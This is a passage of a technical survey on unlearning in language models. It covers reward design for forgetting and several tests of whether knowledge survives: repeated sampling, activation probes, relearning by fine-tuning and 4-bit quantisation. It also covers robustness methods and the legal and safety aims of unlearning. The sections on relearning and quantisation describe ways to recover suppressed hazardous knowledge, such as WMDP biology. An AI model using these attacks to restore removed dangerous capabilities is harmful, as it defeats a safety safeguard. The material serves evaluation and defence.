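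### Choosing what replaces the forbidden answer

The formula behind DPO helps to explain why word avoidance had such different effects. It multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by *e*^(*R*/β), where *R* is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reward only penalises the forbidden answer, the remaining answers keep their original proportions. The replacement for the forbidden answer therefore depends on which other answers the reference model already made likely, and these differ between models of different sizes.

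Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, studied unlearning in models that describe images. A model trained not to say "dog" might instead name an animal that isn't in the picture. Their reward subtracts points for each forbidden word or synonym and adds points for a broader category, such as "animal".

Suppose the original model describes a picture of a dog as "dog" with probability 0.90, "cat" with 0.08 and "animal" with 0.02. A penalty strong enough to eliminate "dog" leaves "cat" at 0.80 and "animal" at 0.20, so the model is usually wrong. If the reward also includes a bonus of 3β for "animal", its original probability is multiplied by *e*³, or about 20. Rescaling then gives "animal" 0.83 and "cat" 0.17, so the model usually gives a true description without naming the dog.

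Jia and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to name the wrong object when describing forbidden images, which weakened the link between image and word. After this stage, 29 per cent of its replies about forbidden objects and 86.7 per cent of its replies about forbidden faces had nothing to do with the image. These figures fell to 0.25 and 1.3 per cent after reinforcement learning with the category reward.

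Replacing "dog" with a broader category works well, because "animal" is a truthful answer that gives little away. Facts are harder to replace this way. If the question is where Stephen King was born, "a city in the United States" is true and vague but still reveals something, and the rubric of Balbastre and colleagues might penalise it as a leak. A refusal is safer, and RULE teaches the model to name the person it won't discuss, so the user knows that the model is declining to answer. The right replacement depends on whether the developer cares more about secrecy, helpfulness or openness with the user.

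### Answers that the model never samples

A bonus can only multiply an answer's existing probability, so it cannot help an answer the model never gives. Jia and colleagues' proof that the category reward reduces false descriptions therefore assumes that the original model sometimes names the category. In practice, such an answer must also appear among the samples, because GRPO computes advantages only for sampled answers. If all eight samples name Bruce Lee's martial art, the reward for a broad-topic answer has no effect.

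Balbastre and colleagues observed this when they ran GRPO without a warm start. After the first pass through the questions, they stopped any run in which no more than 5 per cent of the groups had contained different rewards. With the rubric, five of the ten runs at 0.5B passed this check, two at 1.5B, one at 3B and none at 7B. Larger models seem more certain of the facts about a famous person and so write fewer alternatives.

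The one 3B model that passed the check still leaked in 98.3 per cent of its answers. Its samples must have differed in reward, but partial credit for slightly better answers did not lead it to produce good ones.

Larger groups didn't help either. For word avoidance, runs with 16 and 32 answers per question still failed at 3B and 7B. Clean answers may have been very rare. By Bay and Yearick's formula, for 95 per cent of groups of 32 to contain no clean answer, the model must give one less than about 0.16 per cent of the time.

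The warm start made the wanted answers common enough to appear during sampling. The researchers took about a tenth of the questions about each person and paired them with generated answers of four to six sentences on a neighbouring topic. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs and stopped once more than 10 per cent of its sampled answers earned the rubric's full reward. At that rate, at least 57 per cent of groups of eight sampled answers contain one that earns full reward.

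The warm start and the choice of reward were both necessary, but the warm start alone removed little. Median leakage was close to 100 per cent in the original models, and after the warm start it ranged from 55 per cent at 0.5B to 97.5 per cent at 7B. The 7B model's drop from 97.5 to 1.7 per cent therefore came from GRPO and the rubric. Rewarding word avoidance instead, from the same starting model, only reduced leakage to 50 per cent.

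An instruction can partly take the place of a warm start. Zhang and colleagues, who developed RULE, skipped the supervised stage and instead told the model to forget the person while it generated its training answers. This lowered the forgetting score from 71.4, with neither the instruction nor the warm start, to 44.2. The warm start lowered it to 27.7. The instruction presumably produced some refusals for GRPO to reinforce, but the model scored only 65.5 on neighbouring facts, compared with 73.7 for the full method.

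In Jia and colleagues' experiments with faces, the first stage made forgetting more thorough. With reinforcement learning alone, the model avoided naming a forbidden person in 99.7 per cent of its replies, but when a question suggested the person's name, it avoided confirming the name only about half the time. Using both stages raised the rate of avoiding confirmation to 96.3 per cent.

### Which nearby questions to include

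Balbastre and colleagues trained only on questions about the person to be forgotten, so the reward didn't encourage the models to keep answering other questions directly. Scores on neighbouring facts fell by 5.7 to 12.9 points at 3B parameters, depending on the reward, and changed by less than 3 points at 7B.

The rubric may also have affected answers to unrelated questions. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, the 7B model's score fell from 0.428 after the warm start to 0.328 after training with the rubric, and scores fell at the other three sizes too. The models may have learned to avoid direct answers in general, although the measure also penalises long answers, which the rubric encourages.

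RULE avoids some of this damage with boundary questions, which ask about other people in the same form, and Xu and colleagues refined the idea in KARU. They ranked the retain questions by how close the model's internal activations for them lay to those for the forget set, and gave each question the sampling weight

$$w = 1+\beta\,\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{rank}}{n}\right)$$

where the closest question has rank 1, *n* is the number of questions that count as close, and β here sets the size of the extra weight. With β = 2 and *n* = 100, the model practises the closest question about three times as often as a distant one, and the fiftieth closest twice as often.

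When Xu and colleagues added this weighting to the rest of their method, the score for neighbouring facts rose from 65.3 to 71.1 with GRPO and from 61.6 to 67.7 with PPO. The forgetting score changed by half a point or less. Much of the gain with GRPO reversed a drop from 70.4 to 65.3 caused by another part of KARU, which makes the model less certain of forbidden facts.

Questions close to the forbidden subject are riskier to use when that subject is a field of knowledge rather than a person. A question about J. K. Rowling reveals little about Stephen King, but answering a question about ordinary virology may require the same facts as answering one about a dangerous virus. The WMDP paper found that training on harmless biology could bring hazardous knowledge back.

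## Whether the knowledge is still there, and attempts to remove it for good

If training on harmless biology can bring back hazardous knowledge, the unlearned model probably still held much of it. Researchers have developed four main ways to check for remaining knowledge, and have designed unlearning methods to pass each check. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of gradient-based methods up to mid-2026, found none that made a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

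The tests differ in the kind of access to the model they require and in how they could produce a correct answer even if the model had lost the knowledge.

| Test | What the tester needs | Other possible source of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling many answers | The ability to send prompts | Lucky guesses |
| Reading hidden activations | The weights and some forget-set answers | Patterns the reading tool learns from those answers |
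| Further fine-tuning | The weights and some training data | The new training data |
| Quantisation | The weights | Very little, since rounding adds no data |

### Asking the same question many times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Suppose an unlearned model is asked for an author's birthplace and gives "Lima" a probability of 0.5 and "Santiago", the true answer, 0.3. Greedy decoding produces "Lima" every time, so the benchmark records no leak. Chat services usually sample tokens according to their probabilities instead, so about three users in ten would see "Santiago".

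Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured how leaks build up over repeated attempts. If *S_j* is a score between 0 and 1 for how much the *j*-th answer reveals, their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of *k* answers:

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big]$$

To estimate it, they sampled 200 answers to each question and averaged over every possible choice of *k* among them. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, and *c* of *n* answers leak, the estimate is

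$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of the 200 answers leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak is 2 per cent for one answer, 79 per cent for 64 answers and 98 per cent for 128.

Names and facts usually span several tokens, but this offers little protection because the model tends to complete a forbidden phrase with high confidence once the first token appears. If the first of three tokens has a probability of 0.02 and the other two have 0.95 each, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.018. KARU's results had already suggested this weakness.

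Leakage also depends on two sampling settings. Temperature divides the logits before softmax, so a higher temperature spreads probability more evenly. Top-p restricts the choice to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, extra attempts increased leakage when top-p was 1, even at a temperature of 0.2. When top-p was 0.2, they hardly increased it, even at a temperature of 1. With top-p at 0.2, if the most likely token has a probability above 0.2, it is the only one that can be sampled, so sampling is close to greedy decoding.

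The table gives results for a small Llama model that had to forget 20 of the authors in the TOFU dataset, with both settings at 1. An answer counts as a leak if the correct answer follows from it. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows average performance on retained questions.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8 | 63.5 | 88.6 | 36.9 |
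| Retrained | 16.9 | 38.0 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| NPO | 20.6 | 47.6 | 74.5 | 36.9 |
| BLUR-NPO (a variant of NPO) | 10.9 | 30.7 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
| RULE | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | 39.7 |

The retrained model never saw these authors, so its score of 62.2 must come from guesses. With 128 attempts, a model will often guess the right genre or a parent's occupation. NPO's score of 74.5 is only 12 points above the score of a model without the knowledge, and BLUR-NPO's is below it. The same thing happened with a question about a news article in MUSE, which asked for the new number of the 666 bus to Hel in Poland. After NPO, the greedy answer was an unrelated fragment about debris, but one of 64 sampled answers gave the correct number, 669, as did one of the retrained model's sampled answers.

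Reisizadeh and colleagues also fitted a curve to the growth in leakage, where *L_k* is leak@k:

$$1-L_k=(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma}$$

For NPO, γ is 0.223, so each doubling of the number of answers reduces what has not yet leaked by about 14 per cent. For the retrained model, γ is 0.155 and the reduction is about 10 per cent. The difference between the two rates is better evidence of retained knowledge than the rise in leakage itself.

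On WMDP's biology questions, RMU also leaked more when answers were sampled more freely. NPO's multiple-choice score stayed at 26 per cent, close to chance, because the model was writing gibberish.

The team's proposed remedy, RULE, shares its name with an unrelated method that rewards refusals. It starts with ordinary unlearning. Each later round samples many answers from the current model, adds the ones that leak to the forget set and trains again, with a similar procedure for the retain set. This addresses the weakness of a fixed forget set, which covers only some of the ways a model can state a fact. An earlier approach, which made the model's output less random, still leaked 76.4 per cent of the time with 128 sampled answers.

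RULE's score of 4.1 per cent shows strong suppression, but it is far below the retrained model's 62.2. The model has learned to avoid correct answers that a model without the knowledge would often guess. RULE's suppression was less complete on MUSE's news articles, where its score rose from 15 per cent with one answer to 68 per cent with 128 answers, compared with 23 and 94 per cent for NPO. Its score on retained questions was 20 per cent, against NPO's 30.

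Sampling can also miss information that the model almost never writes. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the birth years, blood types, social insurance numbers and postcodes of 400 invented people, then made it forget some of them. After gradient ascent with a KL term, the model usually wrote nonsense when asked for a forgotten postcode. Yet an auditor with access to its output scores could recover up to 97 per cent of those postcodes, because penalising an answer had left a trace of which answer it was.

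### Reading the hidden activations

A model might also suppress an answer only in its last layers and still compute it in earlier ones. Simple probes that choose between a few options found the Harry Potter model's knowledge largely intact, but such probes did not detect the removed knowledge in models treated with RMU.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which shares four authors with the leak@k paper, used a more capable probe. It is a different paper from the study of linked facts described earlier, which has the same main title. It begins with a mathematical argument for why testing the output and testing the activations can give different results. As with ULD, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a change in the final activation that does only this can't affect the output.

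Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is +1 for an author born in Santiago and −1 for one born in Lima. If the output layer adds three times the second number to every logit, the model's answers don't depend on that number, but anyone who inspects it can still tell where the author was born.

The general result bounds the mutual information *I*, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

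$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\log\left(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

*S* is the sensitive content, *R* the activation, *Z* the next token and *C* the text so far. The average position of the activation along the chosen direction is μ_S, *N* measures how widely that position varies, and τ² is the variance of the noise. ε measures how unequally a step in that direction changes the logits. When ε is zero, the output reveals nothing about *S* beyond what the context reveals, but the activation can hold any amount of information about it. The first bound is informative only if the content varies continuously. For a choice between two cities, the bound drops to zero, although the example shows that the gap can exist there too.

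The theorem shows only that such a gap can exist. To look for one in real models, the researchers gave each layer its own copy of the output layer and trained the copy to produce the forgotten answers from that layer's activations. They trained these probes on 80 per cent of the forget set and tested them on the rest.

Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the probes generally recovered more knowledge than the models' own answers revealed. For example, when asked about a news article on the year Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, the NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model 2000, but probes within four layers of the top produced the correct year, 2005, for both. RMU scored lower than NPO on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, 31.2 against 42.5 per cent, but the probes recovered more from the RMU model.

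These results suggest suppression, but the study lists no retrained model among those it probed. A probe trained on hundreds of answers can learn what typical answers look like and guess, so without a retrained model's score it's hard to tell how much of the recovered text came from the activations.

The team's method, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression), trains against such probes. It minimises

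$$\mathcal{L}_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|L_p|}\,\mathcal{L}_p\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

The first two terms are the NPO loss and cross-entropy on the retain set. In the third, φ* is the best possible set of probes on chosen layers *L_p*, and 𝓛_p is their total loss on reproducing the forget set. Training adjusts the probes to lower this loss and the model to raise it.

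The minus sign resembles gradient ascent, but this term has a limit as long as the probes keep adapting to the model's changes. A probe can always ignore the activations and assign every token the same probability, so the best probe's loss can't exceed the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B on MUSE's news articles, before and after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. SAM and SURE, covered below, are two other attempts at robust unlearning.

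| Method | Forgotten text, before → after | Forgotten questions, before → after | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 40.7 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS resisted relearning best, with scores about 35 and 10 per cent below SAM's. The paper's text gives reductions of 61 and 19 per cent, which don't match its table. On TOFU, 13.0 per cent of answers leaked with PARS, compared with 18.6 per cent with NPO. The paper's introduction calls the PARS result perfect forgetting. After relearning, both rates rose to 20.4 per cent.

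On a membership inference measure for TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. The researchers treat lower scores as better, but a score so far from all the others is a privacy concern because it could reveal which text the model had been made to forget. PARS also took two hours longer to train than NPO on each benchmark, and needed 15 per cent more memory on MUSE and 50 per cent more on TOFU.

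### Recovering facts that the new training did not contain

After relearning, the SimNPO model scores 78.9, well above the original model's 56.3. At least part of that score must come from new learning, since the fine-tuning data included some of the forgotten articles. In any relearning test, a model that regains a fact quickly may have kept it or may have learned it anew.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two. They used facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and proceeded in four steps:

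1. They made the model forget all of the facts.
2. They split the facts at random into two groups, *T* and *V*.
3. They fine-tuned the unlearned model on *T*.
4. They tested it on *V*.

Knowing when Pac-Man came out doesn't help a model work out when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If the model gets the second date right after retraining on the first, the second date must already have been in its weights. Retraining on *T* can bring it back because unlearning suppressed both groups of facts in the same way, so reversing the suppression for one group also reverses it for the other.

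Their strict standard for removal is that even complete knowledge of the weights after unlearning would not help anyone guess the answer to a question. Formally, the mutual information *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) must be 0, where *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning and *Y* is the answer.

They applied this test to Llama 3 8B with four sets of facts: historical dates, general exam questions, WMDP questions with related items filtered out, and invented birthdays. The models learned the first three sets in pre-training and the birthdays through fine-tuning. In each run, *T* had 628 facts and *V* had 157. Unlearning used facts written as ordinary prose, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so the test did not depend on repeating the same wording.

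Three methods took part: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger chose settings that cost no more than 5 per cent of the accuracy on retained questions. Their main measure is

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

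For knowledge from pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent with every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model without the knowledge would still guess a quarter of the answers correctly. If the original model scored 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean that the unlearned model regained about 83 per cent of the accuracy above chance, so unlearning could still have removed only a little of the knowledge.

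Retraining brought back most of the historical dates even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained questions to 25 per cent, so a badly damaged model can evidently still hold the facts.

RMU's recovery rate was again high for the birthdays, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35 per cent. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2 per cent on *V*. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35 per cent is about what complete removal would produce. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally gave some people two birthdays, and with that version retraining recovered the forgotten ones.

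Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes its effects easier to reverse. In TOFU and MUSE, models learn the forget set through fine-tuning, so methods that do well there may fail on knowledge from pre-training, which is what most developers want to remove.

The birthday result is consistent with removal but does not prove it. If unlearning had hidden each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts might not recover the others. To check how well the test detects selectively hidden facts, Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the first half of a model's layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent on the unlearned birthdays and was 82 per cent on the retained ones. Retraining on *T* quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83 per cent.

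The test applies to fewer cases than ordinary relearning. It requires independent facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Making the forgotten state harder to leave

Several methods try to make later fine-tuning less effective. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, start from the idea that relearning is a small change to the weights. They therefore train the model to keep its forget loss low even after the worst small change δ:

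$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

This is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a technique first developed to help models generalise. The worst small change is approximately a step of length ρ in the direction in which the forget loss rises fastest. Taking that step raises the loss to about

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f(\theta)\|$$

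Suppose one set of weights has a forget loss of 1.0 and a gradient of size 50, and another has a loss of 1.2 and a gradient of size 5. Ordinary training favours the first because its loss is lower. With ρ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the loss plus ρ times the gradient size is 1.5 for the first and 1.25 for the second, so SAM favours the second, where small changes to the weights have less effect.

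The team tested the method on Zephyr 7B by fine-tuning unlearned models on small samples of the biology forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions in per cent. The original model scores about 65.

| Fine-tuning after unlearning | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 20 examples, one pass | 43 | 30 |
| 40 examples, one pass | 61 | 50 |
| 60 examples, one pass | 63 | 55 |
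| 20 examples, three passes | 63 | 41 |

SAM slows relearning considerably but doesn't prevent it. It lowered the MMLU score from 44 to 42 per cent, and each training step computes the gradient of the forget loss twice. Averaging the weights from different points in training protected almost as well against relearning from the smallest sample, with an MMLU score of 46 per cent.

SAM also helped when the fine-tuning data consisted of news, school mathematics or film reviews. Such data contains none of the forgotten facts, so whatever the models without SAM recovered must already have been in their weights. The results on MUSE conflict. Fan and colleagues report a consistent benefit, but in the PARS experiments, models unlearned with NPO relearned almost exactly as much with SAM as without it.

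Fine-tuning can also undo unlearning by accident, for example when a customer adapts a model to a new task. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) draws on invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a solution that works across different training conditions. Its method, ILU, adds a penalty based on one fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set. The protection carried over to other tasks. On WMDP, ILU was on average 23 per cent more robust than RMU across six kinds of later fine-tuning, and the models still learned the new tasks as well as before. However, the method requires the extra dataset, and the gain concerns ordinary fine-tuning, which is a milder challenge than a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

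Both approaches change how easily the model can return to its earlier state. Neither includes a step that would erase what the weights hold.

### Copying the behaviour into fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether making a model behave as if it had perfectly unlearned something is enough to remove the knowledge. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They aimed to make the first model forget Korean.

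They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's predictions on both languages until the KL divergence between them was close to zero. They trained a third model from random weights to match the oracle in the same way. All three models behaved almost identically after this training.

Fine-tuning on Korean revealed the difference. The model that had once known Korean relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the oracle. The same happened with models that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Even a thorough comparison of outputs can therefore miss knowledge that remains in the weights. This is a problem for any definition of unlearning that only compares a model's behaviour with a retrained model's.

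Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then used distillation, training a second model (the student) with random initial weights to imitate the first model's (the teacher's) output. The student started without the unwanted knowledge, and the teacher's output contained little of it. The student resisted relearning much better than the teacher, in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Removal of the knowledge is a plausible explanation for this resistance in these experiments.

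The quality of the teacher matters, however. In the arithmetic test, RMU left a model with 62 per cent accuracy on the retained operations and 6.8 per cent on the forgotten ones. Another method, which spreads the model's predictions evenly over all tokens, achieved 80 and 1.3 per cent. Distillation made both models more robust, but it improved the RMU model less.

Training a student from random weights is expensive. To reduce the cost, the team developed UNDO (unlearn, noise, distil on outputs), which only partly randomises the unlearned model before repairing it by distillation:

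$$\theta_{perturbed}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{suppressed}+\alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 2.0 combined with a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.83. Most of the change here comes from shrinking the weight, and α likewise mattered much more than β in the experiments.

A higher α made the model more robust but also lengthened the repair. For Korean, even α = 0.2 made relearning noticeably slower, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power. That is still a large share of a full training run, but it is easier to justify for companies that already distil their models to make them cheaper to run, since they could unlearn before distilling. UNDO also needed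 labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data, whereas filtering requires sorting all of it.

The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. On WMDP, the team used Gemma 2 2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, which leaves three-quarters of every weight's value in place. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but MMLU scores were 4.88 per cent lower on average, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled for too short a time, on text amounting to 0.015 per cent of the original training data. Korean and English are also easier to separate than dangerous and ordinary biology, so the small models' success may not carry over even with more training.

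### Rounding the weights

Quantisation to a 4-bit format allows only 16 values within each group of weights. The simplest version rounds each weight to the nearest of these values.

Suppose each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.2. An original weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4. If unlearning has raised it to 0.47, it still becomes 0.4, and the change is lost. The increase would survive only if it pushed the weight past 0.5. Unlearning often makes small changes to many weights, partly because a retain term keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour, so rounding can restore much of the original model.

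*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) measured this effect. At full precision, models treated with methods that protect utility kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After rounding to four bits, they had 83 per cent. Most also improved on questions about knowledge they were meant to keep, another sign that they had moved back towards the original model. Plain gradient ascent appeared to withstand rounding because it had already ruined the model.

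This is strong evidence of suppression, because rounding uses no forget-set text or special prompts and so cannot teach the model the missing facts. It can also happen without hostile intent, since many people quantise models just to run them on cheaper hardware.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding affected methods very differently on MUSE. On one of four forgetting scores, rounding raised SimNPO's score from 0 to 71.3 and that of NPO with a retain term from 0 to 49.2. RMU's scores fell on all four, so it seemed to forget slightly more. RMU concentrates its changes in three layers, which may make them large enough to survive rounding. But Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed, so surviving quantisation does not show that the knowledge has been removed.

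One remedy is to change the weights by more than the rounding step, but this risks damaging other abilities. SAM might also help, since rounding is another small change to the weights. SURE, the remedy proposed by the 2024 quantisation study, did slightly better than NPO on forgotten questions in the PARS experiments, but after relearning its scores were within two points of NPO's. A developer can test a model at the precision its users will run, but anyone who has the weights can round them further.

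How much quantisation recovers also depends on the kind of data. Hu and colleagues used unlearning to remove the private details of invented people from several models. Quantising those models recovered little of the data, even though most of the postcodes could still be recovered from one model's output scores. A model can therefore pass the quantisation test while still retaining much of the data.

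## Whether unlearning serves privacy, copyright and safety

How much it matters that data stay in the weights depends on why someone wanted them gone. A person who has withdrawn consent may object to a model holding their data even if no user ever sees them, whereas a developer trying to prevent an attack cares about what a user can do with the model's help. Bogen and colleagues argue that researchers and policymakers often blur such aims. They list five mismatches between what people expect of unlearning and what the methods can do:

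- Suppressing an output does not remove the training data behind it.
- Removing training data does not reliably prevent similar outputs.
- The weights alone do not determine an answer, because a prompt can supply information that they lack.
- Harmless answers can serve harmful purposes, depending on the user.
- Removal and suppression both tend to affect more than their target.

They accept that unlearning may help in particular cases, but doubt that it will ever deliver full legal compliance.

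### What a deletion request requires

Article 17 of the GDPR, as Ren and colleagues summarise it, lets people ask an organisation to delete their personal data if it no longer needs the data, processed the data unlawfully, or relied on consent they later withdrew. The right has exceptions, including some for research and the public interest. It is unsettled whether the right applies to trained models. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also draws on data from thousands of other people. Regulators may still seek to have an entire model deleted, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement.

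Whether unlearning succeeds depends on the complaint it is meant to resolve. If someone objects that their data was used in training without their consent, filtering the model's answers doesn't address the objection. Retraining without the data might satisfy them, even if the model could still infer things about them from other people's records. If the complaint is that a phone number keeps appearing in the model's answers, even retraining without the data may not prevent that.

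European law has accepted suppression in at least one setting. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how Google must handle people's requests to remove search results about them. Bogen and colleagues note that Google had to remove the results from the versions of its search engine for EU member states, but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Unlike a language model, a search index keeps its entries separate, so the ruling doesn't settle what a company must do about a model. Suppression and deletion can also conflict, since a filter that keeps someone's name out of a model's answers has to store the name.

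Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable pieces of data. That description fits a benchmark's forget set better than real training data. Deletion laws tend to rely on clear boundaries, such as a user's account, but the text and pictures in a training set aren't sorted by person. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove pictures of someone should cover family photos, or photos with the person in the background. A company would have to answer such questions before it could remove the data, even by retraining the model.

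No current test can certify deletion either, since a clean result shows only that the tester found nothing with the prompts, probes and fine-tuning they used. Some approximate methods have mathematical guarantees, but these are often probabilistic, and nearly all apply to simpler models that sort inputs into categories. Barez and colleagues point out that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while the available techniques offer degrees of confidence. The best evidence of deletion is therefore probably a record of the model's development showing that the data was never used in training.

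The number of requests is also a problem. California's privacy law gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension, which is very little time to retrain a large model. Unlearning is faster, but the damage from each request adds to the damage from earlier ones. If each request removed 0.5 per cent of the model's remaining ability, 100 requests would remove about 39 per cent. Barez and colleagues raise the option of combining requests, but larger batches are not always safer. Jang and colleagues did less damage when they made a model forget passages in successive groups.

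### Wording, plot and style

Copyright covers expression, not facts or ideas, so American courts ask whether a work's expression is "substantially similar" to the original's. Bogen and colleagues stress that no formula can decide this. Exact wording is the easiest part to test, but a new story that follows a Harry Potter novel scene by scene might infringe without repeating a sentence. A model that names Harry's best friends, by contrast, reveals a detail of the plot. Even close copying may be lawful in a parody, and developers who apply an unlearning method can't know what users will do with the text.

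Removing the original works from the training data may not prevent infringing output. CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse because the data include people's own photographs of the character. A filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, so a system that suppresses such output still needs information about the character.

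Retraining may also be unreliable as evidence in court. A company accused of copying could train a model without the plaintiff's work and, if it still produced something similar, argue that the work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data. They also doubt the reverse argument, that a different output proves the work was the cause, since two training runs on identical data can give different outputs.

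A German ruling makes the difference between suppression and removal legally important. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court held that song lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a reproduction, even if the model stores them only as probabilities. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes the judgement as preliminary. It reports that the court also found that the EU's exception for text and data mining does not cover such memorisation, and that the model's operator, not the user, is responsible. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could infringe copyright with a model that never prints the lyrics, and an output filter would not prevent this. Bogen and colleagues report that American courts had so far rejected the claim that models are derivative works.

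Scharrenberg and Sun also tested whether unlearning removes an author's style. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on about 500 passages of Dutch literature from before 1900, translated into English and modern Dutch. Each passage was the response to a prompt asking for a scene like it. They then used NPO to make the model forget about 130 of the passages. Another language model, GPT-5 nano, rated how similar the model's writing was to the originals, from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical), with 0.3 meaning somewhat different and 0.8 very similar. The table gives approximate scores for the forgotten passages across both languages.

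| Measure | Original model | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reproduction | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing style and narrative voice | 0.08–0.18 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.25–0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and setting | 0.04–0.21 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 |

Unlearning removed exact copying and most of the similarity in style. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that a trace of the books remained, because they could not show that the model had returned to its original level on any of these measures. Their prompts may explain part of the difference. They gave the original model only general themes, but gave the other two the training questions, which mention characters, settings and events from the books. Even a model with no memory of a book would probably write something closer to it after such a question.

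The averages also don't show that some outputs still counted as very similar or nearly identical to a forgotten passage on one of the measures, especially in their characters and setting. This matters because a copyright claim can rest on a single output. Scharrenberg and Sun add that legal experts would have to confirm how closely their scores match what a court would decide.

### Dangerous answers from harmless parts

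To use unlearning for safety, a developer first has to decide what the model should forget. Barez and colleagues compare this with designing a reward, because developers discover new ways a harmful ability can appear and have to revise the target, just as they revise a reward after a model exploits a loophole in it.

They distinguish knowledge, such as a single fact, from capabilities, which combine many facts and skills. A model that has forgotten a method for attacking a computer system might work it out again from basic programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry. Someone can derive the formulas of toxic molecules from school chemistry, but a model that had forgotten all of it would be useless for many legitimate purposes.

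A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. For example, someone who already has a recipe for a toxic substance could ask the model to explain one difficult step. The model can help without having learned the recipe, and its explanation might appear in any textbook. The danger of the answer depends on what the user already knows, which no change to the weights can control.

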